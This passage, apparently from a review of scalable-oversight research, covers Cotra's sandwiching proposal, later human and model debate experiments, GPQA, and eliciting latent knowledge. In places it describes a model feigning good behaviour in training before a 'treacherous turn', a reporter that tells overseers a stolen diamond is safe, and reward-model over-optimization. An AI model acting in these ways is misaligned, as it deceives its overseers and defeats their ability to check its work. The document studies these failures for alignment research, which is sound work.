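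The researchers then look for a training procedure that lets those people get the model to do the task better than they could themselves. Ideally, the model's work would also be better than they could recognize or verify without help. This second goal is much harder. Somebody who writes poor summaries may still be able to pick the better of two, and such comparisons are enough to train a model to write better summaries than its raters can. The comparisons stop working once the raters can no longer tell which summary is better. Cotra added that the procedure shouldn't rely on the researchers' understanding of the subject in a way that wouldn't carry over to other subjects.

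The researchers then argue or demonstrate that the process would not need much more human work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each example took 10 or 100 times longer to demonstrate or evaluate. Finally, they study how the trained model behaves and try to remove faults such as lying. Cotra didn't expect this formula to turn out to be the best one, and said she wanted to get work started.

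Cotra also listed conditions for what counts as this kind of work, and treated them as matters of degree. A project should probably fine-tune an existing model with well over a billion parameters, preferably one that generates text or music. Making the model bigger does not count, because the aim is to get more out of a model's existing abilities, so training GPT-4, which did not yet exist, would not have qualified. The finished model should also be useful, or nearly so. She meant this as a check on the task's difficulty, since the alignment problem was probably too easy if the result is of no value to anyone.

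Another of Cotra's conditions was "If you're not dealing with humans, it probably doesn't count". She reasoned that if a model can become superhuman at a task without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task is probably not fuzzy enough. She also ruled out tasks where an existing dataset simply shows what people want. She expected that demonstrations alone would not be enough and that people would have to rate the model's work. She thought self-driving cars mostly failed this test, because their neural networks learned to recognize objects from labelled datasets, and the driving itself could probably be trained on simple measurements such as the distance to other cars.

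The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023 would have had trouble meeting this condition, because they used a small model in place of people and many of the tasks came with an answer key. But Cotra's stated reason for the condition concerned the choice of task, so someone could accept that reason and still think a small model's mistakes are a fair substitute for a person's.

### A step beyond summarization

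Cotra knew of no paper that had completed all the steps. The closest was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which came out of work at OpenAI led by Paul Christiano. By her account, the researchers chose the fuzzy task of summarizing Reddit posts, for which the posters' own summaries had already been collected. Workers rated the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning on those ratings produced summaries better than the posters' own.

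The model surpassed one group of people, but Cotra pointed out that it did not really surpass what the workers could evaluate. The researchers had improved the workers' judgments by training them, checking the quality of their work, combining their ratings and asking easier questions, which she counted as modest progress towards supervising a model beyond its raters' unaided ability. They had also found that optimizing too hard against the reward model produced strange summaries that were repetitive or offensive. The Atari agent had failed in the same way when its reward-model score rose while its game score collapsed. The researchers dealt with the problem by penalizing the summarization model for straying too far from the human-written examples.

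To go further, researchers need tasks on which the raters cannot reliably judge the model, but then they have no obvious way to check whether their training worked. Sandwiching avoids this problem by choosing a task on which better judges exist and keeping those judges away from the people doing the training. Besides non-programmers supervising a coding model, Cotra gave two other examples.

In one example, experts in a field such as economics or physics fine-tune a model to give long answers to questions about it. People who know very little about the field then try to match that performance. In the other example, people fluent in both English and French train a translation model. People who are fluent in only one of the languages, and have at most a dictionary for the other, then try to match it. Cotra noted that Lample and others had done something similar in 2018, but without human feedback.

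In the translation example, the weaker group might have little evidence to judge by. A person who speaks only English can tell whether an English translation is fluent and whether it contradicts itself, but neither check shows whether it matches the French original. To catch a fluent mistranslation, they would have to look up words, ask for a second translation, or get the model to explain its choices.

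Cotra expected that a combination of four kinds of help would be needed:

- models that help people form better judgments, for instance by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarizing relevant papers
- splitting a problem into pieces and giving them to many people
- getting a model to explain what it is doing in simpler terms that its overseers can connect to things they understand
- better ways to train the workers and to separate their good judgments from their mistakes

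The second is close to amplification, and Cotra thought the third might fall under debate or under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The last is most like machine-learning research on wrong labels and shares its limits. For example, if nobody in the group can program, they may all miss the same bug.

Cotra thought such research had only become possible in about 2019. Before then, researchers had hardly any access to models that could exceed human performance on fuzzy tasks, and by the time they gained access, alignment researchers had largely settled on their agendas. Even in 2021, she wasn't sure that models were good enough to usefully help the people evaluating them. If they weren't, she thought researchers should continue with projects like the summarization one and watch for chances to push a model past its raters' judgments.

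### Keeping the experts out

In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that he found sandwiching its most promising part but worried that readers would miss what made the idea interesting. He wrote that the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process", and that no data from them should be used in it. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized this more.

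Under this rule, the non-programmers must start from a copy of the model that the expert engineers have not trained. The rule also affects smaller decisions, such as choosing settings, which COSINE needed clean examples to do. If an experimenter tries twenty ways of helping the non-programmers and keeps the one that scores best against the engineers' answers, some of the engineers' knowledge has got into the result. Read strictly, the rule allows the experts only to set the standard at the beginning and mark the work at the end.

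Another commenter thought ordinary supervised learning would make the project too easy, because people who want expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a collection of such advice. That would produce a better product, but it would not be sandwiching, because the training data would come from the experts. Cotra also doubted that imitation was enough on tasks where the model could outperform the people it learned from.

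The expert standard also has a weakness. The same commenter asked what would happen if the less expert group opposed abortion and the experts supported a right to it. On moral questions, the two groups can disagree without either being mistaken, so training one group to reproduce the other's answers would not obviously be progress. Wentworth replied that controversial moral questions were not the important ones for safety, since a system that worried about them would already share most human values. In practice, sandwiching needs a task on which both groups would agree, given enough knowledge, that the experts' answers are better. Writing code that has to run meets this condition more easily than giving life advice does.

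### Would it work, and would it help?

Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over between subjects without major conceptual progress on outer alignment, the task of specifying what a model should aim for. He thought people already had plenty of evidence from similar problems, such as a business owner working with a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows roughly what the business needs but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The owner stands in for the non-experts and the lawyer for GPT-3. To solve the sandwiching problem, the two would have to write a contract as good as one by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expected the expert owner's contract to be much better, even after centuries of lawyers and clients trying to work together. He had seen the same gap between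 software designers who could program and those who had to rely on an engineer.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that the owner could study the relevant law for a year. That is too expensive for most contracts, but iterated amplification might achieve something similar by having many copies of a model work on parts of the question. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a large team of people who each think briefly to behave like one person who thinks for a long time. Shah conceded that the two need not be equivalent. The plan needs a team of non-experts to be as capable as an expert, however it gets there. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard, and that failed attempts could lead to the conceptual progress Wentworth had in mind.

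The contract example is good evidence that matching the expert is hard, but weaker evidence that help makes little difference, since most owners get a better contract with a lawyer than without one. A lawyer's time is also expensive, whereas a model can answer as many questions as its overseer thinks to ask. Wentworth's deeper worry still applies, because an overseer may not know which questions to ask. He expected any project that relied entirely on human feedback to produce work that looked good to people without being good, and he thought those projects would also have the most impressive demonstrations. He made an exception for sandwiching because the experts at the end can tell whether the work is good.

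Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, had commented on a draft before Cotra published it. Yudkowsky was more positive than she had expected, but he would have described the problem as GPT-3 having medical knowledge somewhere inside it, with nobody knowing where it is or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for research that looked inside the model than for research that changed the training signal and treated the model as a black box. Hubinger agreed that understanding the internals of language models was the most valuable direction. Cotra was interested too, but she doubted that existing tools for studying neural networks would still help when a model used concepts that people don't have. She thought there was room for both kinds of work and revised the draft to make it less committed to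 one approach.

Hubinger also feared that researchers trying to make a model useful at some task would spend most of their time on engineering unrelated to alignment. He suggested asking them instead to make GPT-3 honest, so that it would tell people what it knows. Cotra replied that "honesty" would lead researchers to correct lies and errors that people can already spot. She added that it would exclude projects such as getting non-programmers to supervise a coding model, or getting people who write badly to train a model to write a good mystery story. Hubinger found the first point persuasive and became more favourable to her proposal, though he still expected researchers to waste a lot of time on product engineering.

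#### Treachery and extrapolation

Cotra discussed the "treacherous turn" in the post, the possibility that a model behaves well during training because it knows it is in training, then causes catastrophic harm once it is free to. She called it a weakness that her projects were not designed to uncover this. She argued that almost no other research tackled the problem directly either, apart from some of the theoretical work, which might not succeed. She also expected smaller cases of treachery to appear before a full-scale one, giving researchers with experience of large models a chance to study them. Finally, she thought that a significant part of the risk came from more ordinary failures, which her projects were better suited to address.

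Her second argument depends on researchers noticing the smaller cases. Sandwiching could help, because the experts may see through something that deceived the non-experts. Yudkowsky liked this aspect, and described a test in which researchers try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check the result. He added the conditions that the researchers must not try too many times and that the system must not anticipate the check, but a model capable of a treacherous turn would anticipate it.

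A related disagreement was about what happens once a model outperforms every expert, since sandwiching requires some people who are better at the task than the model. Cotra argued that if a technique had worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability, without using anything from the experts, there was no particular reason for it to fail when a model went from slightly below the best people to slightly above them. As a test beyond that point, she imagined a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could give the same technical help to a group of top analysts and a group of ordinary people, have each group train a copy of the model, and see whether the two copies behave alike. They could also compare the model with one trained on which stocks rose over the following year.

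Yudkowsky listed ways such an extrapolation might fail. The technique may have worked only because the model could not yet understand human psychology in detail, or because the training applied only a little optimization. Or it may have worked because test conditions matched training conditions, which will no longer be true once a powerful system starts to change the world. Cotra's argument covers a small step past the experts, and Yudkowsky's cases mostly concern a large one, so both may be right. A successful sandwiching experiment would then provide some evidence about the next model but very little about a far more capable one.

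#### Commercial overlap

Cotra agreed that this research overlaps with product development, since companies also want useful models, but she pointed out three differences. Researchers keep the size of the model fixed, whereas a company might just build a bigger one. They also seek out difficult tasks and look for methods that work across subjects. Sandwiching deliberately adds difficulty, since no company would normally turn away its best raters and struggle to get the same result from worse ones. She therefore doubted that companies would do much of this research without encouragement.

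Later events support her on this point. About twenty months after the post came out, a commenter observed that there had not been much sandwiching work, while plenty of people were fine-tuning language models with human feedback for various purposes.

She was less sure of her answer to the objection that impressive results would attract more investment in AI. She estimated that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, roughly a hundred times what it spent on the kind of research she proposed. Each dollar for that research would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by a similar proportion, which she thought unlikely. But she accepted that a striking demonstration attracts investors more than a written argument does, and this made her somewhat less enthusiastic.

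### Choosing a task for a sandwiching experiment

One commenter suggested that the weak group could also be people who can do the task but are given too little time or only some of the facts. The drawback, which the commenter also noted, is that the eventual aim is to help people supervise work for which they lack the concepts, and extra time or a missing fact would not give them those concepts.

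A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong turned the general idea into criteria for choosing a project and scored an example project out of five on each. The example uses an artificial restriction of this sort. A model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, while the people who provide the training data see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The questions should require information from several parts of the document.

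The first criterion is an aligned metric, a trustworthy way to tell whether the answers are good, based on experts or some other source of truth. The example fully meets this criterion because people who have read the whole document can check the answers.

The model also has to be capable of outperforming the people who train it. Researchers can test this by training a copy directly on the aligned metric, though that may be expensive. The example scores three on this criterion. The model's only advantage is seeing more of the text, and suitable questions are hard to find. If a single snippet contains the answer, supervision is too easy, and if the answer depends on many snippets, the question might be too hard for the models of the time.

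There must also be headroom, meaning that simple methods, such as training on the weak group's feedback, should leave plenty of room for improvement. They should fall short because the training signal is wrong, not because the model is incapable. In the weaker version of this criterion, a bigger model still does better, but a better signal would help a model of the same size. The summarization project fit this version. In the stronger version, bigger models do no better, or stay far below the best possible performance however large they become. According to the post, the stronger version is preferable because it is closer to the future problem. The example scores only two because a model might already do well with no special training, or after training on documents short enough for the weak group to read in full. Using a bigger model would also be one of the best ways to improve the answers.

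The last criterion is a natural plan of attack, and the example scores four. The plan, which William Saunders had suggested, uses three models:

1. A judge model learns to check whether a snippet supports a given answer.
2. A second model reads the whole document and learns to pick the quotation most likely to convince the judge.
3. A third learns to choose the answer that is most likely to have good supporting evidence.

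People only have to assess a snippet and an answer, which they can do. The plan can fail when a passage is relevant only in light of another, or when a quotation is misleading out of context. In the second case, people would unknowingly approve a wrong answer, and only readers of the full document would discover the error.

Cotra had wanted general methods that would keep working at much larger scales. The follow-up post prioritized simplicity and accepted some task-specific work and methods that would eventually stop scaling, on the grounds that researchers would still learn a lot. This makes experiments easier to start, but it makes their success less informative about other subjects, where Wentworth expected the difficulty to be.

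The low scores for headroom and for the model's advantage suggest how hard it was to find a good task in 2021. Hiding most of a text from the raters creates a gap that is easy to measure but also easy to close, as it was with the masked digits in the 2018 debate experiment. A gap in expertise imitates the real problem better, but it requires a model that has the expertise and real experts to check it.

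### What the post claimed as new

In a footnote, Cotra wrote that the idea of working on narrowly superhuman models wasn't hers, that people at OpenAI and DeepMind in particular had thought along similar lines, and that conversations with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky had shaped her thinking. But she called it a new approach when she compared it with the three kinds of alignment research she saw as common: theoretical work, experiments in small artificial games, and mainstream research on making models reliable or interpretable.

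One commenter questioned even that, since work on human feedback and reward modeling already looked like a standard approach to alignment. Cotra answered that other kinds of research had received much more time and money. She added that if "narrowly superhuman" meant outperforming the trainers' evaluations, not just their demonstrations, nobody had published any such work.

She did not claim that the problem was new, and described it as a small version of the long-term alignment problem that others had already set out. She reported no findings and defined no measure, and the methods she listed were guesses that drew partly on amplification and debate. Her expert-trained model has the same role as the strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment, and the follow-up post's simple training on weak feedback gives a lower point of comparison, but neither post combined the two into a score like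 PGR.

Cotra presented sandwiching as an experimental design that went a step beyond the summarization paper. In this design, a less capable group does the training and a more capable group supplies only the standard. Even so, she named the 2018 translation work as similar, though she noted that it did not use human feedback.

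## Sandwiching experiments with people since 2022

The first experiment based on Cotra's proposal came in November 2022, mostly from researchers at Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) called sandwiching "as-yet-untested" and wanted to show that existing tasks and models were suitable for it. They used "scalable oversight" in its later sense, to mean supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

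They described a full sandwiching project as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and the experts then judge the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method and start again. The eventual goal is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts having to judge the result.

### Ten people and a chat assistant

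Their own experiment was much simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had already trained as a helpful assistant. Five people worked on MMLU, which contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five worked on QuALITY, which contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model to find the relevant parts. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others without it.

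The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the "best prompting" row, the model reasoned step by step 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

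People using the model scored about ten points higher on both sets than the model's best result alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the stories, it helped to ask for a quotation and then look it up.

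But participants were often overconfident, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to give people justified confidence. On questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time for MMLU and 88% for QuALITY.

#### How much of the recipe was left

As in Cotra's proposal, Bowman and colleagues used people who could not do the task reliably alone and a model with knowledge those people lacked. But an answer key replaced the experts, and nobody trained a model during the experiment. Instead, participants had to get good answers from a fixed model by talking to it. The results therefore could not be compared with those of an expert-trained copy of the model, which was Cotra's original standard. Cotra had also asked for fuzzy tasks, but the experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

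The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question, which breaks Wentworth's rule about keeping expert knowledge out. Participants probably learned few useful facts from these answers, since the questions covered very different subjects and accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But they also learned which ways of questioning the model worked.

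Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five. These two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, better than the model, so they didn't count as non-experts. Removing them makes sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it makes it harder to see when the model doesn't help. Even without them, the people and the model both scored 57.2% on MMLU, and the people's combined votes (66.0%) matched the model's best result.

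Two equally good parties can help each other just by knowing different things. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an MMLU question right if they had more than one exchange with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the researchers suggested that some of the gain might have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest.

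That strategy could explain the MMLU result even if participants had no skill at judging the model. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%. If they instead accept the answers of a model that gets 57% of those remaining questions right, they will score about 75%, which is what the MMLU participants achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, and participants scored 77%, so checking the story may have helped there. Both calculations assume that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does equally well on the ones they don't.

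Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered questions that required specialist knowledge, on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could chat with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the second experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also got research guidance from the model. Neither the arguments nor the guidance gave an overall advantage, although reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were incorrect.

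The people in these experiments had little knowledge to contribute, which is closer to the situation that sandwiching is meant to imitate. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Debates about stories

Cotra had more hope for structured methods than for plain conversation. In the comments on her later post about how naive safety efforts could end in an AI takeover, a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about the 2021 proposal. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She thought that carefully constructed versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling might make a significant difference, and that researchers could use sandwiching to test them.

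*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate with human judges, using the QuALITY stories. The New York University researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations as evidence. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always search the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw the arguments as well.

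Workers answered more accurately when they had quotations, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. Workers got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The order was the same for the other questions. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

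One possible reason was that the two writers never answered each other. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added counterarguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university reported a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They called their experiment a variant of sandwiching, with skilled human debaters in place of a powerful AI system. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both sides and continue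 for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 took the experts' role, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, and both people and models as judges. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Without the arguments or the story, people chose the right answer 60% of the time and the judge models 48%, which is about chance with two answers. With debate, people reached 88% and the models 76%. The judge models were "weaker"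 in a limited sense, since they included GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, which couldn't see the story when judging.

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy without debate (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 people | Whole story, 90 seconds | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 people | Whole story, five minutes | 74.8 | 72.2 |
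| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Quotations only | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people | Quotations only | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Quotations only | 54 | 76 |

In the first two rows, "without debate" means judges had the story and quotations but no arguments, and in the other rows it means consultancy. The one-turn figures cover the half of the questions described above. The two-turn figures come from the version where judges had little incentive to abstain.

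### Why the results differed

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate had worked for them and not in the earlier experiments. Their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't look at the story, whereas judges in the earlier experiments may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

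Later results suggest that the most likely reason is that judges couldn't see the story. Khan and colleagues found that people were exactly as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that debates of one and two turns led to equally accurate judgments. Rounds and questions may still matter in some settings, but debate evidently worked without them when judges couldn't see the text. The quotations in the one-turn experiment also support this explanation, because judges benefited when somebody found the right passage, and debate does this for judges who cannot search the story.

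The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. A consultant who defends the wrong answer may never mention the evidence against it, while in a debate one side always argues for the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also tested double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. Accuracy on easy questions was 73.5% for ordinary consultancy, 82.2% for double consultancy and 82.5% for debate, compared with 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7% on hard ones. So most of the gain came from hearing both sides, and letting them respond to each other helped mainly on the hard questions.

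GPT-4 probably did badly in the 2023 experiment because it lacked skill as a debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges also caught it in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments and found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This gives some support to the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can prove what the text says.

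Khan and colleagues pointed out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing. Requiring such quotations is demanding, because much of what a model learns in training has no single source it could quote. The judges also lacked only information, not understanding, as in the digit game of 2018.

### Questions for which reading is not enough

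GPQA, a question set that David Rein and others released in 2023, comes closer to a real gap in expertise. Rein and several others who built it had also worked on the human debate experiment. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how they made it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other experts in the same field and highly skilled people from outside it then answered them. The outsiders could search the web for as long as they wanted.

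The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later judged to be flawed. The non-experts therefore have a handicap that extra time and a search engine don't remove, and researchers still have an answer key to check against.

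GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also guarantees a gap between experts and non-experts. The original experts would score 100% on this subset by construction, so a fair estimate of expert ability needs new experts. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, which was slightly above the non-experts' 34% and well below the experts' 65% on the full set. This is roughly the position that a sandwiching experiment requires.

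### What human judges cost

Even Bowman and colleagues' small experiment required ten people to answer 200 questions each, for at least $20 an hour. Parrish and colleagues chose 14 writers from 112 applicants, paid them about $21 an hour, and needed another 194 people to judge the arguments, yet the result was negative. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to the final results, and ended up with 413 sessions. They developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and added the GPT-4 debaters in July, so the conditions didn't run at the same time.

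Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of their judges' time. They recruited 30 people, kept 21 after training and testing them, and spent five weeks refining the procedure before a four-week test. They selected judges by how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, to avoid using the correct answers in the selection. Only 953 of the 6,476 judgments they collected belonged to the final test.

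Khan and colleagues could also show each story to a human judge only once, because judging a debate about a story teaches the judge something about it. A model keeps no memory between judgments, so the same model could judge every debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order, to cancel out its preference for one position. Doing this with people would have required a second group of judges. Anyone who wanted to compare dozens of methods therefore had a strong reason to replace people with models, even though people were the better judges in this experiment.

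### Sandwiching in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the design, though seldom in full. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to Cotra's proposal than the 2022 experiment was, because it includes the fuzzy task and the human evaluator that Bowman and colleagues left out. The non-expert is a user who lacks either the attention or the knowledge of software development to fully specify what they want or check what they get. The expert only evaluates how well the final document matches the user's intentions.

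Other researchers have studied the same question with different designs. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for people checking the facts in a model's output, a task they already find hard. Search results and evidence helped people trust the assistant about as much as it deserved. When the assistant also showed its own verdict, its confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much. The most useful help left the judgment to the person, much as the quotations had in the one-turn debate experiment.

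*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that are beyond any single expert. Its method uses complementary labels, which only mark a particular answer as wrong. A specialist may be able to rule out the option in their own field without knowing which of the others is correct. With enough of these labels, researchers can estimate a model's accuracy without a full answer key.

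Such cases are becoming more common. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) wrote that models now rival the best people on tasks whose results a program can check, and they counted graduate-level science questions like GPQA among the tasks at which models succeed. They found that most available test sets were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. Hardly any expert group, then, still outperforms the models on exam-style questions, as sandwiching requires. Recchia and colleagues still had a gap between the model and experts in 2025 because they used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, but an experiment with an old model is weaker evidence of how people would cope with a new one.

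Experts probably still outperform models on less clear-cut tasks. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and designing scientific experiments as areas where models lag. Such tasks are also the most expensive to test, because experts have to evaluate every result.

Elasky and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using models instead. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger one proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge could see the whole problem, so it didn't depend on the stronger model to reveal evidence. Test programs determined whether solutions to the 976 programming problems were correct, and answer grids did the same for the 120 puzzles.

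The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer's defence. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, and most of the gain came from rejecting incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate and was cheaper to run.

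This is better evidence about a gap in ability than the story debates provide, but five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledged. They also left open whether a critic would help with fuzzier tasks. As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI developer using oversight protocols like these in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

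## The weak-to-strong experiments of December 2023

OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper is related to sandwiching, but it also draws on research into how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Ajeya Cotra worked on both topics. In December 2021, nine months after her post on narrowly superhuman models, she and two researchers at the Alignment Research Center published a long report on the second.

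### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what a camera will show after a given series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would approve. But a plan that tampers with the camera, or lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake, can produce an equally good video. To predict that video, the predictor must have taken the tampering or the swap into account, so it contains the information people need.

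The obvious remedy is to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it on simple situations, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully when they are unsure. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of events into terms people understand, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers as long as people judge correctly. When a plan is complicated enough to fool people, the translator still reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

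Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If a person misjudges a training video, the simulator scores full marks by reproducing the mistake, while the translator loses marks for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, because they saw many ways to reduce labelling errors and thought training an honest reporter would be hard even without such errors. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labels contain many errors by design, so by the same argument the student should learn to predict its supervisor's labels.

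They tested ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. One plausible failure was enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely it was. For example, the builder might propose penalizing a reporter for the computation it uses, since the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. The breaker could reply that a simulator can also save computation, by stopping as soon as it is fairly sure what a person would say.

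Researchers could also study the question with existing models, as Christiano proposed in the post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Suppose a model knows English and French but its overseers know only English. The overseers train it to answer questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences, then test whether it is also truthful about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry. The training answers here are correct but cover only some kinds of question, whereas weak-to-strong labels cover the whole task but are often wrong. OpenAI's paper doesn't discuss the post, so the similarity isn't evidence of influence.

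### A probe trained without labels

Collin Burns, later the first author of OpenAI's paper, took an experimental approach to the same problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used no labels in training, relying instead on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

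Their method starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The model processes both versions. A small classifier, called a probe, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. If these probabilities are p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, the loss for that question is:

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

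The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe that always gave 50% would make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. With both probabilities at 50%, the loss is 0.25. With 90% and 20%, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The researchers also subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could have just detected which word came last.

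They tested this on six models and ten datasets. Averaged over the five models that had not already been trained on most of those datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, which the researchers treated as a ceiling. OpenAI's team later used a model trained on correct labels in the same way.

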